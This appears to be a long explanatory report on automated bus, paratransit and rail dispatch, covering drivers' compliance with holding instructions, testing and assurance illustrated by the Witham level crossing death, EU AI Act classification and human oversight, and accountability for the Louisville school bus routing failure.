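Drivers can usually see the road better than the software can, but they know less about the rest of the route. If a collision has blocked the road or a held bus would trap an ambulance, the driver should decide. The Georgia Tech researchers reached a similar conclusion in their trials, where drivers had to respond to collisions and construction on the spot. But a driver who leaves instead of holding because the service feels regular cannot see how far away the next bus is, so the instruction is probably right and the agency has good reason to insist on it.

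Nobody will know the reason for most refusals when they happen, so the agency has to look for patterns. If many drivers refuse to hold at the same stop, the stop is probably the problem. If it is next to a traffic light, for example, the agency could move holds elsewhere and stop asking drivers for something unreasonable. This may lose very little of the benefit of holding. Phillips and colleagues simulated a stretch of ten stops, a third of the route, where buses could not receive instructions to hold. The system still kept 85% of its benefit, and 95% once the program was set not to plan holds there.

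If drivers comply with small adjustments but not large ones, the agency could limit the size of its requests, since a two-minute hold that most drivers accept may improve service more than a five-minute hold that most ignore. Rodriguez and colleagues mention a system in San Sebastián, Spain, that restricted how much the holding instructions could vary to reduce drivers' stress and improve compliance.

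If one driver repeatedly refuses to hold, at many stops and in ordinary traffic, a manager should talk with that driver. This is worth the manager's time because, in the simulated results, a single bus that never holds can eliminate a fifth of the benefit. The driver's schedule may have unusually short breaks, which the agency should fix, or the driver may not believe in the system. Showing a skeptical driver the actual gaps between buses on a recent trip would probably work better than a general talk about reliability.

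Closer supervision also raises compliance. In the Georgia Tech trials, drivers followed instructions more diligently because they knew dispatchers were watching. But passing every instruction through a dispatcher created opportunities for confusion, and the researchers recommend sending holds directly to drivers. A screen on the bus would cost less than a supervisor at every stop, though it would remove some of the pressure to comply. The Santiago trial suggests the screen would also fail if it contradicted the timetable beside it.

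Before disciplining anyone, an agency should make sure that it is not giving drivers two incompatible orders. It can require the software to guarantee a break at both ends of the route, and it can exclude instructed holds from punctuality scores. Drivers should be able to refuse an unsafe hold without asking permission, and to give the reason at the terminal so that they don't have to type while driving. If the agency punishes drivers for honest reasons, they will stop giving them, and it will lose its best chance of finding out which instructions were wrong.

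## Assurance: showing that a dispatch system is fit for service

A driver's reason for refusing a hold is evidence about how well the dispatch system works, and so is a dispatcher's override. *Assurance* is the evidence and argument that an agency or vendor offers to show that a system is fit for its intended use. It has three parts:

- *Verification* is checking that the system meets its specification. If the specification allows two wheelchair users per van, a short program can check every plan for a third. Tests can also verify a performance target, such as ADA-PMB's for peak runs.
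- *Validation* is checking that the specification is right for the people and the place. If one rider's powered chair takes up both wheelchair positions, a plan can meet the specification and still leave the second rider at the kerb.
- *Monitoring in use* is checking that the system stays fit for service as traffic, riders, software and working habits change.

The history of one level crossing in Essex includes a gap in each.

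### The crossing at Witham

Motts Lane level crossing was about 700 metres from Witham station, on the main line from London to Norwich. People crossed it on foot or by bicycle 200 to 300 times a day, many of them on their way to or from work. A green light meant it was safe to cross, and a red light and an alarm warned of a train. On the evening of 24 January 2013, a train travelling at almost 100 mph struck and killed a cyclist who had ridden onto the crossing while the light was red.

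The UK Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Fatal accident at Motts Lane level crossing, Witham, Essex* (2014) explains how the crossing should have worked. The signalling had two settings for trains from London. With the "non-stopping" setting, the crossing lights turned red when a train was 1,917 metres away, or 42 seconds at full speed. With the "stopping" setting, the signalling held the train at the platform, waited 75 seconds, turned the crossing lights red and cleared the train's signal ten seconds later. The train then reached the crossing about 44 seconds after the lights had changed, so people there would get much the same warning from either kind of train.

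Some signallers, however, used the non-stopping setting for every train from London. According to anecdotal evidence, drivers of late trains had asked for a clear run through the area, and signallers did not want to send a train towards a red signal in case it failed to stop. When a train was due to call at Witham, this setting closed the crossing before the train reached the station and kept it closed throughout the stop. RAIB found no evidence that anyone had trained the signallers to use the stopping setting, or that local managers knew how this practice affected the crossing.

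Automatic Route Setting (ARS), which normally set the routes there, caused a separate problem even when signallers chose the right setting. To keep the crossing from closing too early, ARS waited until a stopping train was in the platform before it set the route ahead. But the 75-second delay in the signalling worked only if the route was already set when the train arrived. Because ARS set the route later, it bypassed the delay, so the lights turned red at once and the crossing stayed closed for longer. The designer of ARS had apparently not realised that the signalling already contained a delay.

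| Train from London | How long the crossing was closed before the train arrived |
|---|---|
| Not stopping, at full speed | about 40 seconds |
| Stopping, signaller sets the route in advance | 44 seconds |
| Stopping, ARS sets the route | at least 1½ minutes |
| Stopping, signaller uses the non-stopping setting | at least 3½ minutes |

RAIB estimates that before the accident the crossing was closed for about 50 minutes of each two-hour peak, and for up to eight minutes at a time. Waits remained long even after Network Rail, the infrastructure operator, told signallers to use the right setting. Investigators watched 56 people use the crossing one evening, and seven crossed on red, all during a single closure of 4 minutes 39 seconds.

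The settings may have contributed to the death by shaping the cyclist's habits, but this is not proven. The train that hit the cyclist was not due to stop, and the lights turned red about 45 seconds before it arrived, which was a normal warning. However, the cyclist had used the crossing for about six years and may have learned to look for trains instead of waiting for the green light. RAIB calls this only a possible factor. The cyclist may also have failed to pick out the train's headlight among the station lights. Plans to replace the crossing with a bridge had been under discussion for years.

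### What checks could have found

A *verification* test would have run a stopping train through Witham with ARS and the signalling working together, and timed the lights. Testing each system alone could have shown that ARS waited for the train as its designer intended and that the signalling's 75-second delay worked. RAIB found no evidence that any Network Rail staff had measured the actual warning times.

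*Validation* would have raised a different problem. The legal order for the crossing required at least 40 seconds' warning but set no maximum, so a five-minute wait met the requirement. The 40 seconds allowed for horse riders, but RAIB found no evidence that anyone ever took a horse across, and calculated that 11.5 seconds was enough for a person with a bicycle, wheelchair or pushchair. A better specification would have limited long waits as well as short warnings. Under the rail regulator's guidance for automatic half-barrier crossings, a different type, at least half of trains should arrive within 50 seconds of the start of the closing sequence, and at least 95% within 75 seconds.

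As for *monitoring*, Network Rail assessed the crossing's risk about every three years, but the assessments left out waiting times. The 2007 assessment was also based on 54 trains a day, when there were about 260. The people standing at the gate knew about the waits, but the crossing had no telephone for reporting them.

### Is dispatch software safety-critical?

People often argue that dispatch software cannot be safety-critical, because signalling keeps trains apart and drivers keep buses and vans from hitting anything. This is mostly right for collisions between trains, since the interlocking still checks every route that ARS requests.

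That protection depends on people having designed the interlocking correctly. Bickell's *Automation in railway control* describes a case at Milton Keynes in 2008 in which a driver waiting to leave the station saw the signal turn green briefly while another train was still in the section ahead. Some data were missing from the new signalling, and the designer, checker and tester had all overlooked the omission. Such failures are a reason to avoid dispatch decisions that rely on the interlocking more often than necessary, though they do not make the dispatch software itself a collision risk.

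Witham exposes a larger gap in the argument. The interlocking kept trains apart and the crossing lights were correctly red. But a red light protects people only if they obey it, and the signallers' habit and the ARS rule both gave people reasons to ignore it. Software can weaken a safeguard without disabling it. Other safeguards in transit also depend on people's patience or energy. A bus driver prevents collisions less reliably at the end of a shift in which repeated holds have used up the breaks. A van driver cannot help a rider who is waiting outside in a heatwave because the software has moved the pick-up.

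It makes more sense to assess dispatch functions one at a time than to treat them all as safety-critical. Most bad train orders delay service by only a few minutes, and an agency that demands the same proof for them as for an interlocking may end up with no automated assistance at all. For each function, the agency can write down who could get hurt if the software is wrong or late, what else protects them, and whether the software can affect that protection. Recommending that a bus be held may be harmless at most stops but dangerous at one where the back of the bus blocks a pedestrian crossing.

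### Tests before the software takes effect

The easiest test is to replay past days. The software receives old bookings, cancellations and vehicle positions in their original order, and a separate program checks each plan against the limits. This verifies the plans well if the replay doesn't reveal later events early. It is weaker for comparing the software's decisions with the dispatchers', because if the software picks a different van, nobody knows how that trip would have gone. A simulator then has to supply the traffic and delays.

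An ordinary month may also contain none of the conditions that cause trouble. If a fault appears on one day in 100, a test of 30 random days has a 74% chance of missing it (0.99³⁰). The agency should therefore test the system on days with snow, closed roads or broken vehicles, and on made-up scenarios that have not happened yet.

If 1,000 replayed trips produce no breach, the true breach rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence and assuming that the trips are independent. Over Prairie Hills Transit's 111,630 trips a year, that rate would mean about 335 breaches.

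The next test is *shadow running*, in which the software receives live data and logs its recommendations, but controllers do not see them and they do not affect the service. This can reveal problems missing from tidy historical data, such as a vehicle that stops reporting its position or a plan that arrives too late to use. Where the software and the controller disagree, an experienced colleague can judge both choices without knowing who made which. Without this blind review, the agency may count every disagreement as an error by the software, or every one as an improvement.

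Shadow running tests only one decision at a time, because once the controller has sent a different van, the software has to plan from a situation it would not have created. Shadow running also can't test anything that depends on the software's effects. At Witham, it would have recorded when ARS requested a route, but the crossing lights would not have responded, so the lost 75-second delay would probably have gone unnoticed. A simulator that included the signalling would have been more likely to reveal it.

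Bickell summarises a proposal for *staged introduction* by three specialists at Lloyd's Register Rail, a consultancy. They propose that a railway should start with a system that people can run by hand, and automate only routine, well-understood tasks. As it learns how the system behaves in service, it can add advice on harder decisions. It can fully automate an area only if the advice there proves highly reliable. The specialists warn that controllers will ignore, bypass or switch off automation that arrives too early.

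This is sensible, but it leaves open what "highly reliable" means, and software can look more reliable than it is while people are still checking its advice. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, 30 of them bad, and dispatchers reject 25 of the bad ones. Only five bad decisions reach the service. If the agency removes the dispatchers because of that record, the number rises to 30. The evidence for moving to the next stage therefore has to include the recommendations that dispatchers rejected and what would have happened if they had accepted them.

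The evidence for these practices is uneven. Researchers have used replayed bookings and simulators to compare planning methods, but those comparisons do not test how well a replay predicts failures in live service. Neither the Chicago bus pilots nor the South Dakota project tested whether introducing software in stages is safer than launching it all at once. The Lloyd's Register proposal comes from a review of human factors in railway control, not from a trial. For now, the case for shadow running and staged introduction rests mainly on the reasoning that mistakes do less harm when they affect no one or only a few people.

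### Changes after the launch

Test results apply only to the version and settings that the agency tested. If the agency later corrects the boarding time at a clinic from four minutes to ten, every van that stops there has six fewer minutes for other riders, and some afternoon bookings may no longer fit. The correction may still be right, but before making it, the agency can replay the past month with both values and see who would lose a trip.

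Someone other than the person who wants a change to a setting should approve it, and the software should record the old value so that staff can restore it. Controllers need to act quickly in a snowstorm, so the agency can test a range of settings in advance and let controllers adjust settings freely within that range. Any change beyond that range could expire at the end of the day unless someone renews it.

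Some safety law already covers changes of this kind, although it was not written for AI. On British railways, the common safety method requires a company proposing a technical, operational or organisational change to decide whether the change is significant for safety. The criteria include how novel and complex the change is, and how easily the company could monitor and reverse it. In the United States, Part 673 of the federal transit regulations requires larger agencies to have a process for assessing changes that may introduce new hazards.

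Both procedures begin when someone identifies a change, but the signallers at Witham never proposed one. They chose a setting that the system offered, and the choice became a habit. To find such habits, an agency has to record which settings controllers use and compare them with what the designers assumed. One of RAIB's recommendations was to search for other places where local signalling practices might be keeping crossings closed for too long.

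The same review should include override records and results from simulator sessions, since fewer overrides may mean either better software or less careful dispatchers. The agency should also measure effects that the software's objective leaves out, and give people outside the control room a way to report them. For example, an optimiser that minimises only train delay does not account for waits at level crossings.

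### Where the EU AI Act applies

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest requirements for permitted systems on those it classes as *high-risk*. These requirements include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Under the European Commission's current draft guidelines, most software that dispatches buses and vans would probably fall outside this class.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. These delays are final because they are part of Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, as ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026) reports.

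The guidelines are not final. The European Commission's consultation ran until 23 July 2026, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year, but none had appeared by early December. Even the final version will not be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges.

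The Act defines a *safety component* as a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunctioning endangers people or property. For regulated products, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats either condition as sufficient. AI qualifies if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce a danger, or if it has some other purpose but its failure would be dangerous. For example, software that makes a household gas appliance more efficient has no safety purpose, but it is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide.

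The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) set stricter criteria for Annex III, which includes road traffic management. An AI system must perform one of six listed safety functions, such as detecting a danger or limiting harm. The guidelines exclude tools that merely inform, organise or optimise. The system's user must also be a road authority or an operator of intelligent transport systems that a member state has officially designated as critical. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) notes that the same system would fall outside the class if an undesignated organisation used it.

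A bus-holding program or a paratransit planner would have difficulty meeting any of these conditions. It manages a fleet rather than road traffic, its purpose is a regular or efficient service, and a bus company is not normally a road authority. The European Commission's general overview, *AI Act*, gives transport as an example of critical infrastructure, but road traffic is the only transport listed in the critical infrastructure part of Annex III.

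The draft's examples do not clearly separate high-risk systems from others, though. AI that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, while a tool that only analyses traffic flow is not. The only public transport example is a tool that translates between a control centre and drivers, or between drivers and passengers. The Commission classes it as high-risk because clear communication contributes to safety, yet translation looks like the kind of supportive function that the same draft excludes. Read literally, the draft could classify software that translates a dispatcher's instruction as high-risk, but not the software that determines the instruction.

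The Commission also includes a traffic control system, partly because its failure could cause gridlock and obstruct ambulances. This reasoning is based on consequences, although the draft's general test for infrastructure is based on function. An agency with a borderline system would benefit from recording its reasoning and checking it again when the final guidelines come out.

Dispatch software could also become high-risk because Annex III covers AI that allocates work on the basis of individual behaviour or personal traits, or that monitors and evaluates workers. A program that sets the same hold for any driver does neither. If the agency trains the program to predict which drivers will ignore a hold and to give them different duties, its classification could change, even though its purpose is still to space out buses.

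### Trains, trams and metros

Rail comes under Annex I. The Commission's example of a rail safety component is an AI system on a train that monitors speed limits to prevent collisions and derailments. To be high-risk, the AI must also be, or be part of, a product that EU law requires to undergo an outside assessment. Software that only advises a train dispatcher might not be part of such a product.

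Witham is a useful test of the consequence route. ARS follows rules that people wrote, so it may not count as AI under the Act, but a learned system could do the same job and make the same mistake. The European Commission counts programming and timing errors as malfunctions. It defines endangerment as an increase in hazard, and excludes inconvenience that involves no safety hazard. A lawyer could describe a five-minute red light as an inconvenience, or as a hazard because some people will stop obeying it. What RAIB's investigators saw supports calling it a hazard, but a provider who had never watched the crossing would probably call it an inconvenience.

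Even a high-risk classification would have limited effect on the railway. The EU's rail interoperability directive is listed in Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, and only a few of the Act's articles, not including the human oversight requirement, apply directly to Section B products. The EU has to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future rules under the rail directive. That directive does not cover metros or trams, so AI that dispatches a metro could fall outside both of the Act's high-risk annexes.

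### What Article 14 requires

Where Article 14 does apply, the provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the risk, the context and how independently the system acts. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
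- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or bring it to a safe stop.

Article 26 separately requires the organisation that uses the system to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

Together these cover most of what a controller needs to stop a bad recommendation. The signallers at Witham could already override ARS but did not know how their choices affected the crossing. The first item on the list would address that. The main omission is time. A regulator might decide that oversight is not effective if a dispatcher has four seconds per recommendation, but neither article sets a minimum time or mentions workload. An agency can write a minimum into its own specification and test it at rush hour.

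Unlike many machines, a dispatch system may not be safe to stop just by switching it off. If staff switch off a paratransit planner at five o'clock, the vans are still on the road with riders on board. The agency needs to decide beforehand whether drivers should keep following their last checked manifests, and work out how many trips the dispatchers can manage by hand.

Agencies with older software may have longer to comply. According to McCann FitzGerald, Annex III systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company therefore has more reason than a public transit agency to postpone improvements to an old system.

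### Standards for software that learns

The AI Act was meant to come with technical standards. If a provider follows an official *harmonised standard*, its system is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. By October 2026, only one such standard was available for high-risk AI, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. European Parliament Research reports that the rest were still in development, and that the delay was one reason for postponing the rules.

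Railways have had software standards for much longer. In Europe, EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 in 2023. Under these standards, developers trace each requirement through the design and code to a test, and they use stricter methods where a failure could put people in greater danger. This suits a rule such as "do not clear the signal until the route is locked", because an assessor can find the lines of code that enforce it. A neural network has no such lines because its behaviour comes from thousands or millions of numbers set in training, and retraining can change all of them at once.

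EN 50128 advised against using AI to correct faults in safety-related software. Much dispatch software is not claimed to have a safety function, so this advice does not rule out AI in the control room. Developers can also keep the learned model away from anything that needs strict proof, as ADA-PMB's developers do by using it only to give the solver hints. An assessor can then concentrate on the constraints, the final check and the connection to the signalling, and test the learned model mainly for whether it saves time.

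## Accountability: who answers when automated routing fails

Tests and standards make failures less likely, but when a van does not come, the rider still needs someone to explain why. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For a transit agency, the forum might be its board, a regulator or the public. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* points out that the consequences can also be good. An agency that praises a dispatcher for a well-reasoned override is also holding that dispatcher to account.

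A person can cause harm without being the one who should explain it. A driver who follows a faulty route sheet may leave children at the wrong stop, but the people who wrote and checked the sheet have to explain the fault. *Legal liability* is a duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty, and a company can settle a claim without explaining anything. *Blame* is a judgement that someone did wrong, and people often make it long before anyone has established what happened.

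Several parties usually have a hand in an automated routing decision, and each can explain a different part of it.

| Party | What it decides | What it should be able to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Software supplier | The method and what to ask the agency | How the software got this plan from these inputs |
| Agency | The limits, the priorities and the launch date | Why it chose those limits and thought the system was ready |
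| Contractor that runs the vehicles | Staffing, training and maintenance | Whether it had the drivers and vehicles the plan assumed |
| Controller | Whether to accept or override a recommendation | What they knew at the time and why they chose as they did |
| Driver | How to carry out the instruction | What happened on the road |

An agency that hires other companies to write its software or run its vans keeps its own duties to riders under US paratransit rules.

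### Louisville, 9 August 2023

The failure in Louisville, Kentucky, involved school buses, not public transit. It arose from routes planned in advance, so no controller accepted the software's recommendations one at a time. The case is still useful because the supplier, the school district and an outside auditor have given conflicting public accounts of it.

Jefferson County Public Schools was short of drivers, so it hired AlphaRoute, a Massachusetts company, to stagger school start times and redesign the routes to use fewer buses. The district had ended the previous school year with 731 routes, and AlphaRoute's plan in July 2023 used 567 buses. On the first day of school, the last child got home at 9:58 p.m., according to the television station WHAS11. *A District's Bus 'Disaster' Highlights a Nationwide Driver Shortage* (Blad, 2023) reports that the district then cancelled six days of classes.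 High schools stayed closed for a seventh.

The school board hired Prismatic Services, a consulting company, to find out what had gone wrong. The company's audit, *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, came out in March 2024. In the audit's GPS data from the first day, 68% of recorded morning arrivals came after the opening bell, and 16% of recorded afternoon arrivals came more than 45 minutes after dismissal. Some of these late arrivals may be false because the district had not set up the GPS boundaries around its schools properly, but Prismatic thinks it unlikely that all of them are.

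### What the contracts left open

The district agreed to pay AlphaRoute $858,167 over about two years without inviting other companies to bid. AlphaRoute itself wrote the letter explaining why no other company could do the work. According to WHAS11's *Auditing company blames JCPS and AlphaRoute for August bus fiasco*, a district spokesperson said AlphaRoute was the only company the district could find that also optimised start times. Prismatic knew of several firms that offered routing help, but this doesn't show whether any of them could also optimise start times.

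Prismatic also criticises the district for not checking references, and cites AlphaRoute's earlier trouble in two Ohio cities. *The tech company touting its MIT connection that stranded Kentucky school kids* (Loller, O'Brien and Schreiner, 2023) reports that Cincinnati hired the company in April 2022 and that Columbus began running its routes that autumn. Louisville signed its first contract in June 2021, before these problems arose, but it could have asked both cities about the company before signing a further agreement in November 2022 or extending it in March 2023.

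That November agreement was a "data privacy agreement" with a short description of services attached. It called for start times "based on relevant district objectives and conditions" but gave no date for delivering bus routes. The last invoice the district paid was dated 20 July 2023, before the new routes had carried any children. By paying before the service had worked, the district gave up its simplest means of holding the supplier to account.

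### The timing limits

AlphaRoute asked the district to fill in a spreadsheet of limits and preferences, and later added its own notes. Prismatic compared the two.

| Setting | District's answer | AlphaRoute's later note |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each stop | "60?" seconds | 30 seconds |
| Time for each student to board or get off | "10?" seconds | 5 seconds |
| Arrival before the opening bell | "15-20?" minutes | 5 minutes |
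| Longest ride | 60 minutes, a former target that the district had already extended | 70 minutes, or 90 for magnet schools |

AlphaRoute told WHAS11 that it had made the changes at the district's direction. The version of the spreadsheet that Prismatic reproduces lists the new figures but not who approved each one or why, so it cannot settle the disagreement.

The first two changes halve the time allowed for stops. For a bus picking up 48 students at 12 stops, the district's figures allow (12 × 60) + (48 × 10) = 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes, while AlphaRoute's allow 10. If the district's figures were right, a bus making three such runs could be half an hour late by the end of the morning. The question marks suggest that the district was guessing. Timing the stops for a few mornings would have given both sides a better estimate.

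The GPS data fit this explanation. At schools that started at 7:40, 45% of recorded arrivals were late, compared with 74% at 8:40 and 82% at 9:40, as one would expect if delays carried over from run to run. But drivers on unfamiliar routes would also have fallen further behind as the morning went on. Some of their route sheets were more than 30 pages long and left out directions between runs.

Another limit failed because the district and AlphaRoute understood it differently. The district let buses arrive up to 40 minutes before the morning bell or after the afternoon one. Some staff thought they had told AlphaRoute to use this allowance only in exceptional cases, but in its January 2023 report to the district, AlphaRoute treated it as generally acceptable. The optimiser could then use fewer buses by making children wait. In the afternoon, almost a quarter of the plan's assignments sent one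 bus to two or more schools with the same dismissal time, so children at the second school had to wait even if every bus ran on schedule. Principals also found some runs that the plan scheduled outside the 40-minute limit.

The spreadsheet also had no question about whether students who use wheelchairs need longer to board, and the finished plan did not account for some disabled students' legally required equipment. A paratransit agency that let a supplier write all the questions could end up with the same gap.

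### Late routes and added stops

The district had expected most routes in March and the special education routes in May. According to Prismatic, AlphaRoute delivered incomplete routes on 10 July and final ones on 17 July, a little over three weeks before school began.

AlphaRoute's chief executive, John Hanlon, told the public radio station Louisville Public Media that the company delivered a plan in May that it intended to be final, but that the district then asked for another and did not send the new student data until mid-June. Emails obtained by the station support part of this account. On 13 June, a district manager sent AlphaRoute files under the subject line "Data for Alpha Route Final Scenario". Prismatic's founder, Tatia Prieto, replies in Louisville Public Media's *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board* (2024) that the May files were incomplete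 and that AlphaRoute had shared them so that staff could check stop locations. The June email shows that the district supplied new data late, but not what the two sides had agreed in May, which a contract with delivery dates and a definition of "final" would have made clear.

They also disagree about stops. After the July delivery, the number of stops rose about 15%, from 33,363 to 38,389. AlphaRoute said that the district had added the stops without updating travel times or the later runs of the same buses. Superintendent Marty Pollio accepted this criticism. According to Loller and colleagues, he explained that new students had enrolled and parents had asked for different stops, and that "we did not properly add the time" drivers needed.

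Prismatic argues that many of the added stops repaired faults in AlphaRoute's plan. It says that the plan, among other faults, gave no stops to about 1,500 students who had kept places at their old schools, mostly left out two schools, and lacked stops at daycare centres. Hanlon called the claim about the two schools "100% untrue" and said that fewer than 100 students lacked a morning or afternoon stop.

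Prismatic's estimates add up to 5,018 stops, almost the whole increase, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks. The largest item, 3,000 stops, assumes that each of those 1,500 students needed a new stop in the morning and another in the afternoon. Some of them probably lived close enough to share stops. Neither the district nor AlphaRoute could tell Prismatic how many stops staff had added for each reason.

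AlphaRoute's explanation is also unlikely to account for all the lateness. The roughly 2,500 extra morning stops probably made a tight plan worse, but they average only four or five per bus across 567 buses. Even at a minute each, the stops themselves would take less than five minutes, though detours could add much more on some routes. Lateness also continued long after the first week. When Prismatic surveyed principals that winter, none at the schools with the latest start times said their last morning bus arrived by the bell.

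### Who could have stopped the launch

The people who first saw the problems could not cancel the first day of school. Transportation coordinators, who normally planned the routes, found faults as soon as they received AlphaRoute's version in mid-July. Their director told Prismatic about asking to join the planning months earlier and being refused. Among principals who answered Prismatic's survey, 77% said they had major concerns when they first saw their routes. One school's leaders pointed out that some buses would arrive more than an hour after dismissal, and the central office essentially told them to see what happened on the first day.

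The elected school board had the authority to intervene, but its members said nobody had told them about the problems. When the board approved the new start times in March, it had heard much about the aims but little about the trade-offs. AlphaRoute had told district staff in January that a plan with about 570 buses meant longer walks and rides, but had not said how many students it would affect.

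The superintendent's leadership team was best placed to act, because it had the warnings and the power to propose a delay. Several days before school began, district leaders had a report listing more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late. They could have postponed the start of school or opened a few schools first, though they could not go back to the old routes because they expected to have only about 550 drivers. The district had planned to begin with a small number of schools in August 2022, but chose instead to change everything at once a year later. Postponing would have been unpopular, but the district lost six days of classes anyway.

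AlphaRoute could not postpone the opening, but it had a duty to be clear about the state of its work. A company representative later told Prismatic that the July routes were only meant to be "about 80% complete". If so, the district needed written notice of that in July.

### Taking responsibility and giving answers

Pollio took responsibility almost immediately. WDRB's *JCPS superintendent apologizes for bus issues, outlines planned solutions* quotes the superintendent as saying the problem "lies squarely on my shoulders, and my team's shoulders", and Pollio later declined to blame AlphaRoute. He did more than many leaders do, and he gave a partial explanation about the added stops. But a board cannot learn from an apology who approved a boarding time of five seconds, and further questions can seem unnecessary when a leader accepts all the blame.

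The board did keep asking, and the audit cost about $224,000. Louisville Public Media's *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit* (2024) reports that management agreed with 16 of the audit's 17 recommendations. Management rejected the advice to name a manager for each outside contract, saying the district already did so, and accused Prismatic of misrepresenting the facts in its comments to the board.

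AlphaRoute accused Prismatic of a conflict of interest because Prismatic also advises school districts on start times and routes. Prieto replied that the company sells neither algorithms nor routing software. The concern is still reasonable, because Prismatic compared Louisville unfavourably with a Maryland district where it had worked, and after its presentation several board members were interested in hiring it for the next year's routes. Prismatic's judgements about the quality of the plan should therefore be treated with caution. The concern matters less for the GPS data and the contracts, which came from the district.

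WHAS11's *AlphaRoute, the consulting company JCPS used, says it did not use AI* quotes the company as saying that artificial intelligence had "not once been a part of our work" with the district. Loller and colleagues report that AlphaRoute had promoted its machine-learning technology to school districts. Both can be true, since a company may advertise a method it does not use for every customer. Whether AlphaRoute used AI for JCPS could matter under a law that covers only AI, but the district and AlphaRoute have the same questions to answer either way.

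The district stopped using AlphaRoute and hired its own routing team, although it had already paid the company in full. In April 2024, the board approved cuts to bus service for magnet schools, so some of the heaviest consequences fell on families who had made none of the decisions.

AlphaRoute has since worked in paratransit. Roman (2025), in *Boston's MBTA, AlphaRoute Redefine Paratransit Efficiency with NDSP Optimization Breakthrough*, describes a tool that Boston's transit agency uses to decide which trips to pass to outside providers. The article accompanies an industry award and reads like an advertisement. It reports an average saving of $22.88 per outsourced trip in 2024 and better punctuality, but gives no figure for punctuality. It also states that the tool "optimized" more than 99.83% of the trips entered, which does not measure how many vans came on time.

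Louisville is weak evidence against the Boston tool, which has a much narrower job and uses GPS records to improve its travel times. But the chain of responsibility is longer in Boston. If an outsourced van never arrives, the cause may be the tool, the agency's criteria, the provider or the driver. The rider should be able to complain to the agency without first working out the cause.

### "The controller accepted it"

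Accepting the software's recommendation makes a controller responsible for a bad trip only if the controller could have known that the recommendation was bad, had control over the outcome and had a better option. The trip's record may show who clicked "accept", but that alone does not establish that these conditions were met.

Suppose the software allows four minutes for boarding at a clinic where it takes ten. A new dispatcher accepts a trip there, and the van reaches the next rider late. The dispatcher does not know the boarding time is wrong and cannot change it, and the only other van is 40 minutes away, so none of the three conditions holds. All three would hold if a driver had radioed that the van's lift was broken and the dispatcher had sent it to a wheelchair user anyway, with another van free nearby.

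Many cases fall between these. An experienced dispatcher may know that the boarding time is wrong and have reported it twice. The agency then has to explain why it ignored the reports, and if another van was free, the dispatcher should explain why they accepted this trip. Even in the case of the broken lift, where the dispatcher is responsible, the agency still has to explain why its software recommended a van that could not carry the rider.

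The transportation coordinators in Louisville were in a similar position. Staff had added stops without properly adjusting the times, but the coordinators had received one training session on AlphaRoute's software, in July, and were estimating the extra driving time with Google Maps and Waze. When they added a stop to a morning run, they had no easy way to tell which other depot ran the matching afternoon trip. If they didn't add the stop, a child would be left without a bus. The coordinators could explain what they had done, but their managers were responsible for explaining why they had to work that way.

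### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people in this position can take the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The term compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room did not directly display a crucial water level, and another reading misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that the newspapers left out the people who designed the control room and the managers who kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble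 with a clogged pipe.

Louisville fits the idea only in part. Some district employees suspected the transportation department of sabotage, although leaders had largely excluded it from the planning. But the superintendent publicly took responsibility, and the audit criticised senior staff and the supplier far more than the coordinators or drivers. The people closest to a failure are not always blamed for it, and they may be at fault.

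One reasonable objection to Elish's argument is that people take less care when they do not have to answer for their decisions. If a dispatcher could get into trouble for overriding a recommendation but never for accepting one, the safest course would be to accept every recommendation, even one to send the van with the broken lift. The opposite rule would encourage needless overrides. An agency can avoid both problems by judging whether each decision, to accept or to override, was reasonable given what the dispatcher knew and the time they had. An override may have been reasonable even if the second van then got stuck in traffic.

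The objection also applies to managers and suppliers. If a click makes the dispatcher solely responsible, the people who choose the boarding times and the launch date have less reason to be careful. They usually have more time to think than dispatchers do, and their carelessness can do more damage because their decisions usually affect far more trips. Dispatchers should answer for what they could see and change, and by the same standard, managers should answer for the settings.

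### Records that make an answer possible

To explain a decision months later, an agency needs to know what the software and the controller had in front of them at the time. In the invented case with three vans, a useful record of the wheelchair user's trip might contain:

- *Inputs:* the vans' positions, passenger lists and expected travel times at 9:31
- *Limits in force:* pick-up by 10:30 and rides of up to 60 minutes, with the date of each setting and the name of the manager who approved it
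- *Recommendation:* Van C at 10:28, with Van B rejected because of a 65-minute ride
- *Decision:* the dispatcher overrode this at 9:33 and sent Van B
- *Reason:* the other passenger agreed by phone to the longer ride.

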